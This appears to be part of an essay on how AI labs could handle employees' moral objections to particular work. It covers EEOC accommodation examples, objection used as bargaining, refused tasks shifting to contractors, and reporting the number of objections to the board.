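Two examples in the EEOC manual show the difference between declining and obstructing. In one, a pharmacist who will not dispense contraceptives signals discreetly to a colleague, who serves the customer. His employer can accommodate that. In the other, he leaves callers on hold and walks away from customers without telling anyone, and the employer may discipline or dismiss him. At a lab, the engineer may decline to repair a training run, but she may not change its passwords, hide its documentation or pressure colleagues who agree to take over.

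Objecting to the company's whole purpose is not misconduct, but no accommodation can resolve the objection. Someone who believes that any contribution to frontier AI is wrong should be able to leave on decent terms, with a reasonable notice period and the freedom to say why they left. The lab should decide whether someone can stay based on which tasks they will do, not on how alarming their opinions are. Evan Hubinger, for example, thinks AI may well kill everyone and still leads alignment research at Anthropic.

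### Objection as a bargaining tool

Managers may worry that staff will appeal to conscience to get better work or to change company policy, and some staff would use their leverage. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine learning researchers, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. But people often do less than they predict in surveys. A Georgetown University study, described in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), found that ethical concerns largely did not deter AI professionals from working with the Pentagon.

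Suspicious timing can justify further questions. The EEOC manual gives the example of Bob, who paid union dues for 14 years, quarrelled with a union official and announced a week later that his religion forbade union membership. The union could ask him for more information. A lab could do the same if an engineer raised a moral objection to a project the week after failing to get a promotion on it. Equal pay and equally demanding replacement work would remove most of the incentive to fake an objection.

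A group that refuses work to get a contract cancelled is bargaining openly, and may have good reasons. OnLabor's *Organizing for Morality in High Tech Part Three* sets out the argument that people should be able to express their moral convictions through their work, and that an employer who denies them this can dominate them. It quotes a Google worker who found it "gut-wrenching" that software she was proud of went to the US immigration agency ICE. Her software was already finished, so a right to refuse future tasks would not have helped her. Her case supports giving staff a say in what the company sells, as the DeepMind unions want. A procedure for individual refusals can't give them that say, and a lab should not pretend that it does.

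### Who ends up with the refused work

The procedure could also shift troubling work onto people who can't risk refusing it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a guide for teaching mathematicians, warns that the threat of dismissal may be enough to silence someone with a mortgage or a family. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) cites researchers who say that resisting such tasks could be "career-limiting". For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns in software work. They found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, and concluded that staff need collective power as well as help recognising ethical problems.

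This is probably the strongest criticism. A famous researcher can refuse work without a procedure, while a contractor who labels disturbing transcripts may be too afraid to use one. A lab can reduce the problem by opening the procedure to contractors, asking for volunteers before it assigns refused work to anyone, and recording who ends up doing it. If the record shows that distress tests keep moving from permanent staff to contractors or people on employer-sponsored visas, the lab should change how it assigns the tests. None of this helps someone who fears that asking will end their contract, so a union or another representative should be able to make the request on a worker's behalf.

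### Missing tests and missing doubters

A safety test may not get done if everyone qualified to run it objects. If the lab's rules bar it from releasing the model until the test is run, executives will have a strong reason to find someone willing to run it.

If everyone troubled by distress tests stops running them, the people left may be the least likely to notice when a test is crueller than it needs to be. Similarly, if everyone with doubts about a self-improving model moves to other projects, few people on its team will question it. A lab could let objectors comment on the test plans and safety reports of projects they have left, as long as they don't use this to hold up the work.

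A lab that offers reassignment will still lose some of its most scrupulous staff. Antonin (2026) writes in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety, but he objected to the race between labs, and no transfer could have resolved that. Biddle reports that Sofia Liguori left DeepMind over its current military contracts, which reassigning her would not have ended. Reassignment is more likely to keep people with narrow objections, like the engineer who will train every model except one.

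Quiet transfers can also hide how many people object to a project. If four of the eight engineers on a project ask to leave it on moral grounds and four managers each arrange a quiet transfer, the board may never learn that half the team thought the work was wrong. The lab should report the number of objections to each project to its board, without names.
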